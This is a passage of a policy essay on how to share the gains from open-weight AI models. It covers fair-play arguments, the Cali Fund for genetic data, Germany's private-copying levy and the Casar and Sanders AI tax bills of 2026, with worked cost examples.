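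The principle of fair play explains more directly why someone who benefits might owe something in return. H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have kept the rules can demand the same from others who benefited. John Rawls added conditions, including that the arrangement must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits. The principle would apply, for example, to a neighbor who drinks from the village well but skips every turn at cleaning it.

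Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't give you something you never asked for, such as a book thrown into your house, and then demand payment. In his main example, your neighbors set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, with music and stories. Nozick thought that even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes.

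A. John Simmons replied in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that Nozick's listener had merely received a benefit, while fair play applies to people who accept one. Some benefits, such as music in the street, reach people whether they want them or not. People accept such benefits only if they take them willingly, know that they come from a cooperative effort, and think them worth what they are asked to contribute. Other benefits reach only people who go and get them, and getting them counts as accepting them.

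By that test, the agency's owner accepted a benefit by downloading the model. An owner who bought access from a host without knowing who had trained the model could more plausibly claim to have received a benefit without accepting it. But fair play requires people to do their part under the rules of the enterprise, and the rules here require very little. Covenant AI released the model under an Apache licence, which allows free commercial use as long as people keep certain notices when they pass the model on. An owner who follows the licence has done everything the contributors asked.

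The contributor also accepted benefits by collecting the TAO, and owes the other participants honest work in return. Submitting copied updates would clearly violate fair play. The contributor may also owe something to the people who wrote the training data. A fifth of INTELLECT-1's main data mix was computer code, and many programmers who publish code do so in projects that have shared rules and rely on a lot of unpaid work. They resemble Hart's cooperators more than someone who once posted a restaurant review does. But if they chose licences that let anyone reuse the code, they too asked for little in return.

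Under fair play, payment also goes to the wrong people if the aim is to help those who lose from AI, because the debts are owed to those who took part in the enterprise. The translator took no part in training the model and so has no claim, unless the training data included some of the translator's work.

The agency's customers, who now pay $6 for a document that used to cost $80, have an even better defense than its owner. The price fell for everyone, and most of them did nothing to cause it. Simmons would probably say that they received a benefit without accepting it in the relevant sense. He used the same distinction to argue that most citizens have no fair-play duty to obey the state, because they merely receive benefits like national defense, though states still tax them for it.

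## How levies replaced individual duties for genetic data and home copying

Governments had to deal with scattered users long before anyone could download an AI model. Two older cases involve companies that download genetic data to develop drugs and other products, and people who taped music at home. Both groups owed something for what they used, but nobody could collect from them one at a time. In each case a collective system replaced the individual duties, with very different results.

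### Why gene sequences escaped the contracts

Many useful plants and microbes live in poorer countries, while the companies that can profit from them are mostly in richer ones. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty of 1992, recognizes each country's rights over its own genetic resources. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty of 2010, a company that wants a sample generally needs permission from the sample's country of origin and a contract that sets out how the benefits will be shared, for instance through a royalty.

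Suppose a detergent company wants to use an enzyme from a microbe in a Peruvian hot spring. It signs a contract with Peru and pays 2% of its sales. Peru knows who owes the money because the company had to ask for the microbe.

But a university team may already have put the microbe's gene sequence in a public database. A rival can then download the sequence, have a laboratory build the gene from scratch, and put it into yeast that produces the same enzyme. Because the rival doesn't need the microbe itself, it never asks Peru for anything. Some countries think the duty to share should cover such data, and a few have written this into law, but they can't collect from a company they don't know about.

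Contracts are also poorly suited to the way researchers use genetic sequences. A drug developer may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to find one useful pattern, and databases often don't record where a sequence came from. The treaty's members first took up the problem in 2016, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Guide for Parties*, and needed eight years to agree on a response.

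### What the Cali Fund asks companies to pay

Governments responded by setting up a single fund at a conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. Their decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), covers openly published data that no earlier contract restricts. Companies that use such data pay into the Cali Fund once a year, without having to work out which country each sequence came from. The money goes mainly to developing countries for conservation and research. At least half should support indigenous peoples and local communities, where national law and circumstances allow.

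The suggested payment is 1% of a company's profits or 0.1% of its revenue. It applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years:

- $20 million in total assets;
- $50 million in sales;
- $5 million in profit.

Public databases, universities and public research institutes are exempt from paying, as are companies that don't use the data. The list of sectors that may benefit includes drugs, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and AI services related to genetic data.

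A company with a 10% profit margin would pay the same amount under either rate. A drug company with $1 billion in revenue and $200 million in profit would pay $2 million under the profit rate or $1 million under the revenue rate. The decision leaves open which rate applies, so the company would presumably choose the cheaper one.

None of this is binding. Companies "should" contribute, and the decision invites governments to adopt laws or policies that encourage contributions. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet knew of no country that had such a law or was discussing one. The United States, where many of the largest drug companies are based, has never ratified the underlying treaty.

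The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 20, 2026, about 20 months after it opened, it had received $7,085. The British firm Prozomix had paid $5,000, the Belgian firm E-BIOM $1,085 and the British start-up TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged a further $3,571. A company with $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit would owe $50,000 at either rate, about seven times the total the fund had received.

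Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. A company with $10 billion in revenue would contribute up to $10 million a year. In return, it would get a certificate that it had shared its benefits fairly that year. Companies worry that national authorities won't accept the certificate and will make them pay again. They also want safeguards on how recipients spend the money.

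Drug makers object to the fund's design. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations said that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use the data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports, based on documents, that the federation had also lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

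Part of the industry's complaint is reasonable, even though it has an interest in paying less. Suppose a company has $1 billion in revenue, only $10 million of it from a product developed with genetic data. At 0.1% of total revenue, it would owe $1 million, or a tenth of that product's sales. Charging by product would be fairer to this company, but somebody would have to establish which products depend on genetic data and to what extent. The Cali Fund bases contributions on total profit or revenue partly to avoid that work.

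### What changed at the October 2026 conference

Governments had planned to settle the thresholds and rates at their next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, which ended on October 31, 2026. They approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). But the conference president's draft decision on genetic data, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, only reaffirmed the suggested rates and referred a study of them to a committee. It invited views on charging by product or service, and on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of the data. A new working group would report to the following conference, in Ecuador in 2028. If the final decision matches the draft, companies won't have firm rates before 2028, and payment will still be voluntary.

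The draft was much more precise about spending. If the fund reached $150 million before the 2028 conference, its steering committee could start paying out under a temporary formula. Half the money, $75 million, would go to developing countries. They would divide $15 million equally, $7.5 million by income (with more for poorer countries), and $52.5 million by an index of each country's importance for biodiversity. The other $75 million would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, with nine-tenths of it going outside the developed countries. To reach $150 million, the fund would need about 21,000 times what it had collected by October.

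Other sources produced far more money. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding was announced at the conference, including $560 million through the Global Environment Facility, which governments pay into. But governments are not reliable donors either. Developed countries missed their target of raising at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, according to Carbon Brief.

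### How Germany came to charge the makers of tape recorders

In the 1950s, tape recorders let Germans copy music at home. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1955 that they needed permission to do so, even for private use. GEMA, the society that licenses music for composers and publishers, could therefore ask anyone who taped music at home for a fee, but it had no way to find out who was doing it. GEMA tried to make shops record the names of people who bought tape recorders. In 1964 the court refused, partly because GEMA could have used the names only by checking what people did in their own homes.

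According to the Compendium of Cultural Policies & Trends, Parliament's Copyright Act of September 1965 introduced a standard levy on audio equipment, which collecting societies would administer. These organizations, such as GEMA, license works and collect money for many rights holders at once. People could now tape music at home without asking permission, and the companies that made the recorders owed the rights holders money instead of the people taping.

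The levy has since spread to computers, smartphones, tablets and external hard drives. Manufacturers, importers and dealers owe a lump sum for each device they put on the German market, according to *General Questions* by ZPÜ, a joint body that the collecting societies founded in 1963 to claim these payments. The law lets only collecting societies claim the money, so an individual songwriter can't bill a manufacturer such as Samsung.

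Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 tablets in Germany and the levy is €8 each. It pays ZPÜ €800,000 and tries to recover the money by charging customers about €8 more per tablet, as lawmakers intended. *Guidelines Copyright Levies*, from the German digital industry association Bitkom, describes the levy as a tax on consumers that manufacturers pay for practical reasons. Charging the people who make the copies "would not be practicable", according to GEMA's *ZPÜ (Central Organisation for Private Copying Rights)*.

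ZPÜ passes the money to the collecting societies, which divide it among their members. The societies don't know which songs or films the owner of a particular tablet has copied, so they rely on estimates based on figures such as how often a work is sold or broadcast. They also have to decide who counts as a rights holder. Broadcasters receive a share for films and recordings they produce themselves, but not for broadcasting as such. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice found no serious breach of EU law in this arrangement and noted that paying broadcasters more would leave less for other rights holders.

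Manufacturers have to pay the levy, but they can argue about the amount. *Copyright levies for consumer electronics now also effective in Germany* (Kühn, 2019) describes how industry associations and collecting societies negotiated for years before agreeing in 2019 on rates of up to €12 per device for a range of consumer devices.

### Buyers who copy nothing

A flat levy also falls on devices that nobody uses to copy music. Spain had a similar system, and the collecting society SGAE claimed the levy from a Spanish company, Padawan, on its sales of blank discs and MP3 players from 2002 to 2004. Padawan refused to pay because SGAE charged for every disc, whether the buyer wanted it for private or professional use (Intellectual Property Watch, *European ruling could reshape collective copyright levy system*, 2010). A Spanish court ordered Padawan to pay €16,759.25, according to a press release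 from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2010). Padawan appealed, and the appeal court in Barcelona asked the EU court how the levy should work.

EU law lets countries allow private copying if rights holders receive "fair compensation". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* in October 2010 based that compensation on the harm that copying does to authors. In principle, the people who copy should pay for this harm. Because they are hard to identify, a country may instead charge the companies that supply the equipment, which can pass the cost on in their prices. The law may presume that private buyers use all the functions of what they buy, so nobody has to prove that they copied anything. But a country may not apply the levy indiscriminately to equipment that is clearly reserved for other uses and never reaches private users.

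A hospital that buys 1,000 hard drives to store X-ray images should therefore not bear the levy. At €12 a drive, the exemption would save it €12,000. A person who buys one of the same drives for holiday photos still pays €12, even if they never copy a song. The court's presumption about private buyers allows this mistake. The hospital's use is easier to check because a buyer seeking an exemption has a reason to show who it is and what the drives are for.

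The Padawan ruling left levies themselves lawful (Letai, 2010, *Private Copying Levy in the Eye of the Storm*). Spain nevertheless abolished its levy soon afterwards and paid rights holders from the general state budget. That spared manufacturers the work of collecting, but it made every taxpayer contribute, including companies that the ruling had protected. The EU court rejected the Spanish scheme in 2016. It held that a country may in principle pay rights holders from its budget, but the cost has to fall on the people who copy (*Fair compensation for private copying cannot be funded through general state budget*, 2016).

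### Why one system raises money and the other does not

The two systems differ most in whom they charge and whether those companies can refuse.

| | Cali Fund | German copying levy |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that use genetic data | Makers, importers and dealers, who can pass the cost on |
| Is payment compulsory? | No | Yes |
| How much | $7,085 in total by October 20, 2026 | Up to €12 per consumer device under the 2019 agreement |
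| Who may be overcharged | Large companies that use little genetic data | Buyers who copy nothing |
| Who receives the money | Developing countries, indigenous peoples and local communities | Authors and other rights holders |

Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading* converts $1,000 to about €850. At that rate, the fund's total would be about €6,000. A €12 levy on about 500 devices would raise the same amount. The Spanish court ordered Padawan alone to pay almost three times as much.

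Of the four conditions for a payment, the Cali Fund roughly meets the first three: it specifies the kind of company that should pay, a measure of its gain and a recipient. It lacks the fourth, a means of enforcement. Finding the payers is not the problem, because large drug and cosmetics companies are far more visible than people with tape recorders, and many publish their profits. Landry cautioned that the small sum does not by itself show whether the fund is a success or a failure, and the German levy has had sixty years to develop. But time alone won't give companies a reason to pay if their competitors don't.

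Germany could charge suppliers because anyone who wanted to tape had to buy a recorder, fairly few companies made or imported recorders, and the levy could be added to the price. The nearest equivalent for genetic data would be to charge the databases. Most of them are public and give the data away, and governments wanted to keep them open because scientists everywhere depend on them. The 2024 decision therefore asks databases to tell users about the fund, but not to charge them.

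Sequencing machines do have a price, and a levy on them would be closer to the German system. But a university that sequences local plants would pay it, while a drug company that only downloads the results would not. A levy on suppliers works best when the product's buyers are also the ones who should pay.

### How far the comparison reaches open AI models

Open-weight models, like gene sequences, are files that anyone can copy without telling the people who produced them, and a final product may combine many of them. Drug companies can deny that a particular sequence mattered much to a medicine, just as a bank could deny that its profits came from an open-weight model such as Kimi. A charge on total profit would avoid that dispute, but would take too much from a bank that hardly used AI.

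A fund for AI wealth would have a harder task than the Cali Fund, because companies in every industry use AI, while most of the Cali Fund's potential payers belong to a few industries. But a model's developer can attach a licence to the weights, as Moonshot does, and claim money from hosts. Genetic sequences in public databases have no licence that could include a charge, because the databases ask scientists to confirm that the sequences they submit carry no restrictions on sharing.

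Self-hosting is more like home taping, since the developer has no record of it and checking would mean inspecting the deployer's computers. The deployer still has to buy or rent hardware, and a few companies supply most of the chips, so a levy on AI chips could follow the German approach. Deployers who use an ordinary laptop would escape the levy, but the largest models need much more powerful hardware.

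But a flat levy is a poor measure of the gain from AI. A home copying levy compensates for a small harm per person, so a wrong charge costs somebody a few euros. With AI, the gains from the same hardware can vary widely. Suppose an insurer and a research charity each buy 20 chips. The insurer saves $10 million a year with them, and the charity earns nothing. A levy of $5,000 a chip would take $100,000 from each. That is 1% of the insurer's first-year savings, but the charity would have no earnings from the chips to cover it. Exempting charities would help, just as the Padawan ruling helped businesses, but companies that gain very different amounts from the same chips would still pay the same levy.

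German manufacturers and their customers also benefited, because the levy came with a law that legalised home taping, which had been unlawful without permission. The Cali Fund tries to offer a similar exchange through its certificates, but their legal effect is still uncertain. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and follows its licence already has permission, so an AI levy would give them little in return. AI developers who face lawsuits over copyrighted training data might value such an exchange more.

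Both systems also began with recognized rights. Composers owned the copyright in their songs, and a court had confirmed that taping needed their permission. Countries had rights over their genetic resources under a treaty. These rights gave governments a starting point for deciding who should receive the money, and in Germany they gave collecting societies grounds to sue. A translator who has lost work to AI has no comparable right to a share of the model's revenue.

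The people whose writing and code developers used for training are most like the copyright owners paid by Germany's home-copying levy, because many of them own copyrights too. A levy for them could use much of the German system, including its collecting societies. But it would pay people for the use of their work, so a translator whose translations were not in the training data would get nothing. To pay that translator, a legislature would have to create a new class of recipients, such as everyone in a declining occupation or every resident.

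The lack of an existing claim also gives a legislature more freedom. The copying levy compensates for a specific harm, so EU law ties it to the size of that harm and to the people who cause it. A charge to share AI wealth would not have to follow either rule. A government could fund the payments from general taxation, which the EU court did not let Spain do for home copying.

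## Two bills in the US Congress that name a taxpayer

The Cali Fund asks companies for money but can't make them pay. In the summer of 2026, members of the US Congress introduced two bills that would tax AI companies whether or not they had promised anything. One would take a percentage of their AI sales and spend it on creating jobs. The other would take half of their shares for a public fund, much like the one OpenAI had proposed to fill with donations.

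Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on shares, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the bill on sales, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), on August 6. It went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

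### A tax on AI sales that rises with unemployment

The Casar bill (H.R. 10044) would create an excise tax, a tax on a particular activity rather than on income in general. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, describes the "covered persons" who would pay as those who develop foundation models, sell access to them or modify them. A foundation model, such as Claude or Kimi, is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt. The tax is meant for large companies, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, but neither source gives a size threshold.

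Each year, a covered person would owe the higher of two amounts:

- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process;
- 3% of its revenue from AI services, including certain deals with affiliated companies.

Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the bill measures both tokens and revenue because companies could escape a tax on tokens alone by changing what they call a token.

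At these rates, the revenue test will usually determine the tax owed. A company that sells $100 million of tokens at market prices owes $2 million under the token test and $3 million under the revenue test. The token test produces more only if the tokens are worth over one and a half times the revenue, as they might be at a company with a popular free chatbot. If the company in this example also gave away $80 million of tokens, it would owe $3.6 million. But Casar's office describes the tax as covering the tokens that companies "sell", so the free ones might not count.

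If all of Anthropic's sales counted, it would owe about $980 million a year on its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026, or about 30% of its adjusted operating profit. A host with a 5% profit margin would lose 60% of its profit to the tax unless it could raise its prices. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model usage.

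The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and both rise if it goes higher. The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. A recession unrelated to AI would also raise U-4 and could therefore raise the rates, though the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. U-4 also leaves out some of the harm AI does, since a translator who still gets a few hours of work a week counts as employed, even if most of the work has gone.

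All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care and construction. The jobs would be full-time, with health insurance and paid family leave. Casar prefers this to sending everyone a small basic income, which he called "dystopic". If each job cost $70,000 a year, Anthropic's $980 million would pay for about 14,000 of them.

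Many economists would rather tax corporate profits than something businesses use to produce their goods. Casar replied that AI sales would grow as AI replaced workers, while profits might have nothing to do with AI. That is a reasonable argument for a tax meant to pay for lost jobs, but AI sales also grow when AI replaces no one, as when a hospital buys a model to read scans it had no staff for. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warned that a specific tax on AI would slow its adoption and do "far less than its supporters hope".

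Open-weight models get a different rule. Casar's office says the company deploying such a model pays the tax "if that model is used by the company to reduce workforce costs." Unlike Kimi's licence and the EU's rule for modified models, this tax could reach a bank that runs Kimi for itself.

### How the Sanders bill would take half a company

The Sanders bill, numbered S. 4825, taxes any corporation or partnership that has more than $200 million a year in gross receipts, or sales before costs, from four kinds of business:

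- AI data centers;
- chips, servers and other hardware for AI;
- "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations;
- advanced robotics.

The 10²⁵ figure matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the Treasury would adjust it every year as training methods improved. Companies under common control would count as one, so a group couldn't split itself up to stay under $200 million.

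Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill covers far more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although Osmonbekov describes it as a tax on those three. Nvidia would also owe half its shares, because it sells AI chips. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, presents the bill as a tax on the biggest AI companies. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would need to be worth $14 trillion in total for it to reach $7 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth about $2.4 trillion, so the fund's advertised size depends on companies like Nvidia.

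A company would pay by creating new shares. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half of the 200. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Anthropic would issue about 16.9 billion shares. If Anthropic's total value didn't change, its share price would halve, and so would the value of the founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund. The public would gain about $703 billion in shares, and charities would lose about $91 billion of what Anthropic and its founders had promised.

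Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Sanders called this a "one-time" tax. But under the U.S. Senate bill, whenever a company later issues shares to investors or employees, it must give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, the fund owns half of it, and the company raises $20 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $220 billion, of which the new investors own $20 billion. The fund's stake rises from $100 billion to $110 billion without the fund paying anything, while the earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $100 billion to $90 billion. AI companies raise money often, so this requirement could matter as much as the first payment.

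The bill also requires an AI company to separate from every other kind of business within 90 days. Microsoft, for example, would have to split its AI data centers from Word and Excel. Read literally, the rule would stop a company in another line of business from owning shares in an AI company. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's stake to 60%. The penalty for failing to file a return would be $1 million.

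### Why take shares and not cash

The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have argued for taxing AI companies in shares, which a company can pay even if it has no profit or spare cash. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Investors still value them highly because they expect profits later. A tax paid in shares takes part of those expected profits now, without taking money the company needs for computers or wages.

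When a tax is paid in shares, the government also doesn't need to know what the company is worth. It can take half of OpenAI's shares whether the company is worth $500 billion or $2 trillion, while a cash tax on the company's value would lead to disputes over that value. Shares also carry votes, and under the Sanders bill a commission of seven people would vote the public's shares and put its own representatives on company boards.

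Shares are much less convenient for paying people. The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. For a $7 trillion fund, that is up to $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million Americans. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, paid each eligible Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. The monthly payments in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) would require a fund of about $82 trillion at a 5% payout.

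The fund would struggle to pay even $1,030 a year in cash. Paying out 5% a year on its half of Anthropic would take about $35 billion, and Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is running at about $3.2 billion a year, far too little to cover that through dividends. The fund would have to sell shares, which the bill doesn't require it to do, or the government would have to find the money elsewhere. The Public Benefit Fund would have the same difficulty, but it isn't committed to an annual payout.

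Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a different objection. As Leddy reports, DeHaven argues that the government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns. It also buys from them, investigates them and can sue them. Halting the release of a dangerous model, for instance, could cost the government's own fund billions of dollars.

DeHaven also notes that the funds of Norway and Alaska came from resources those governments already owned or controlled. The bill treats AI as a public resource too, because companies built it from books, code, conversations and ideas that are part of everyone's history. That may justify a public share, but it doesn't explain why the share should be 50% rather than 5%. The same reasoning would apply to a small open-weight model trained on the same books, which the bill doesn't cover. It also doesn't justify paying only Americans,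 since the books came from all over the world.

The commission's goals could also conflict. They include workers' welfare, public safety and the environment, and the bill lets board representatives pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests. If representatives persuaded an AI company not to sell a tool that would replace a million workers, they might save those jobs but reduce the value of the fund, and so everyone's payments.

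American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that government representatives who share the same goals and sit on the boards of rival companies could end up coordinating the whole industry. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but that ban would be hard to enforce. If directors at five companies all voted to slow cuts in hiring because the law required them to protect workers, a court would struggle to determine whether they had coordinated.

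### What four actors would owe

Both bills easily cover a company like Anthropic, because it is American, sells access to its own models and has shares. The next table applies them to a foreign lab that gives away its model's weights, an American host that earns $300 million a year selling access to that model, an insurer that runs the model on its own servers and cuts 500 jobs, and an unincorporated network that trains models on its members' computers. The amounts for the Casar bill are based on the starting rates and the description from Casar's office.

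| Actor | Casar bill | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign lab | Nothing, if it sells no access | Nothing, if its AI receipts are $200 million or less |
| US host | $9 million a year, if the ordinary rule applies | Half its shares |
| Insurer | About $120,000 a year, if it used the model to cut the jobs | Probably nothing |
| Training network | Nothing, if it gives the model away | Nothing at today's scale |

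The foreign lab owes nothing because it has no revenue, but most real labs have some. Moonshot, for example, has annual recurring revenue above $200 million, and "any corporation" in the Sanders bill is not limited to American ones. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on more than 16 trillion tokens, the training took more than 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb. Moonshot might then owe half its shares, worth $25 billion at the valuation it has been seeking.

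Collecting the shares from a foreign company like Moonshot would be hard. The bill overrides a company's own rules on issuing shares, which would work on a Delaware corporation, and it stops an American AI company from escaping by moving its headquarters abroad on paper. But Congress can't make a foreign registry record new shares in a foreign company, and the threat of a 60% stake would have little effect on a company that refuses to hand over any shares. The US government might be able to seize money that American hosts owed Moonshot under a revenue-sharing deal. Moonshot could avoid that by letting American hosts use its models for free, so the tax might lead it to give away more.

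The American host is the easiest of the four to tax because it has a US address, customers and accounts. Under the Sanders bill, it owes half its shares for selling a model above the compute line, even though it didn't train the model. The problem is that the full duty starts at a receipts threshold. A host worth $2 billion with $199 million in AI receipts owes nothing, but if it sells another $2 million of access, its shareholders lose half the company. A sensible host close to the threshold would therefore stop selling near the end of the year.

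It is less clear what the same host would owe under the Casar bill. The host sells access to a foundation model, so under the ordinary rule it would owe 3% of $300 million. But the model is open-weight. If the special rule for such models replaces the ordinary one, the host would owe nothing because it hasn't used the model to cut its own staff. Its customers might owe the tax if they are "deploying" the model. If both rules apply, the government could tax the same tokens twice, once when the host sells them and again when a customer uses them to replace workers.

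### Proving that a model cut a job

The open-weight rule seems aimed at the insurer. Suppose the insurer employed 500 claims handlers at $90,000 each, including benefits and payroll taxes. It installs Kimi K3 and within a year has cut all 500 jobs. That saves $45 million a year before the cost of the servers.

If 200 of the 500 retired and the insurer didn't replace them, it may say that it had planned to shrink anyway. If another 200 worked in an office that it closed, it may say that it closed the office because of the rent. An official would have to estimate how many people the insurer would have employed without the model to decide whether it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The insurer knows much more about that than the official does.

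Congress doesn't yet have the records it would need. Osmonbekov reports that the Casar bill's sponsors have backed separate bills that would study AI's effect on jobs or make large employers disclose AI-related layoffs. A bipartisan Senate bill would track layoffs in which AI is "a substantial factor". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called the existing data "fragmented and incomplete" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), one of the sponsors. Better reporting would help, but employers might become less frank about AI once an honest answer meant they owed tax.

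Some companies could save on labor without cutting a job. A new insurer that used Kimi from its first day would never have hired the 500 people, so it would have no workforce costs to reduce. Only the old insurer would pay the tax, although both used the same model for the same work. A translation agency that stops sending documents to a freelance translator doesn't dismiss anyone either. Whether it has reduced its "workforce costs" depends on whether freelancers count as part of its workforce.

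A legislature could avoid these questions by taxing every large company that runs an open-weight model, regardless of what happens to its staff. That would be simpler, and closer to how the Casar bill treats companies that sell access to their own models. But it would also tax a hospital that used such a model to see more patients with the same nurses.

### Pricing tokens that nobody sells

The insurer sells no AI, so it has no AI revenue to tax, and its tax would depend on the value of its tokens. Suppose it handles 10 million claims a year, and each uses 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At the price most hosts charge for Kimi K3, the tokens would be worth 60 cents a claim, or $6 million a year. A 2% tax would be $120,000.

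The insurer could argue for a lower price. Kimi K2.5 would cost 9 cents a claim from the cheapest host mentioned earlier, which would reduce the tax to $18,000. Tax authorities face a similar problem when one part of a company sells to another, and they look for the price that unrelated parties would have agreed on. Hosts publish that price for an unmodified Kimi K3. If the insurer has fine-tuned the model on its own claims, nobody else sells the same thing, and the two sides would have to argue from the prices of only somewhat similar models. Both sides would also depend on the insurer's own token count, which raises auditing problems.

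All this effort would raise very little money. The $120,000 is about 0.3% of what the insurer saves on labor, or $240 for each job it cut. It wouldn't pay for two of the new public jobs at $70,000 each, and a dispute over whether AI caused the cuts could easily cost both sides more than the tax. Tax rates would rise with unemployment, but even a tenfold increase would take under 3% of the savings.

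Casar's office says the tax would help cancel out a tax break that companies get for automating jobs. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, says no such break exists, because firms can deduct the full cost of their workers but have historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. Payroll taxes, however, do favor automation. If the 500 workers earned $70,000 each, the insurer used to pay about $2.7 million a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes on them. It pays none on the model, and $120,000 makes up only a small part of the difference.

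The insurer would also owe ordinary corporate income tax. If its servers cost $6 million a year, the other $39 million of savings would add about $8.2 million to its tax at the 21% federal rate, assuming it didn't pass the savings on to its customers. That is nearly 70 times the token tax, and collecting it wouldn't require proof of what the model did.

The Sanders bill probably wouldn't apply to the insurer, whose receipts come from insurance. The bill's definition of an AI data center includes buildings and equipment used to run models "at scale", a term it doesn't define, so a large insurer's server room might qualify. But the $200 million has to come from the AI business, and a company that uses a model only for its own claims doesn't sell anything from its server room.

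The bill would at least reveal some self-hosting. Any business that bought more than roughly $30 million of AI hardware or services in a year would have to report the amount and the seller to the tax authorities. The reports are meant to identify sellers, but they would also show who had bought enough hardware to run large models privately.

### Taking shares where there is no company

Today's training networks fall below the Sanders bill's thresholds. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations in the bill, and Covenant AI's $10.2 million sale of crypto tokens was far below the $200 million threshold. Under the Casar bill, a network might count as the developer of a foundation model, but if it gave the model away, it would have no sales to tax. A company that ran the model and cut jobs would face the same rule as the insurer.

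Suppose a future network passes both of the Sanders bill's thresholds. It trains a model with 2×10²⁵ operations, keeps the weights within the network and earns $250 million a year by selling access, which its software divides among 10,000 contributors. No one has registered a company. The bill could still apply, because it covers partnerships, and US tax law defines a partnership broadly enough to include an unincorporated group or pool that carries on a business. The bill would take half of the rights to a partnership's capital or profits.

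In this network, those rights might be crypto tokens that entitle their holders to part of the fees. The software would have to create as many new tokens as already existed and send them to the Treasury. Somebody would have to write that change, and the contributors would have to install it. If a few people controlled upgrades, a court could order them to make the change. If nobody controlled upgrades, the order would have to go to thousands of contributors in many countries, each of whom would lose half of their future income from the network by obeying.

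The Treasury could try to collect from the contributors it could find in the United States, since partners are often liable for a partnership's debts. But the Sanders bill requires the tax to be paid in newly issued interests. A contributor couldn't pay with half of the tokens they already hold, and couldn't create new ones without the rest of the network. The $1 million penalty for failing to file a return is the only part of the debt a contributor could pay alone.

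## Taxes on AI usage and computing power

Under both bills in Congress, officials have to decide whether a company is in the AI business or has used AI to cut jobs. A government could avoid that by taxing each use of AI or the machines that do the computing. Translating a document with an open model takes computing power no matter who made the model.

### A surcharge on the sale of tokens

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax, a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. The AI company would owe the government a percentage of what it bills for tokens. Rates could differ between families of models, and companies with revenue below some threshold would be exempt.

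The tax would go to the country where the customer is. If someone in Argentina bought tokens from an American company that runs its model in Ireland, Argentina would collect the tax. The company would gain nothing by moving its computers to a low-tax country, and countries without an AI industry would still get revenue.

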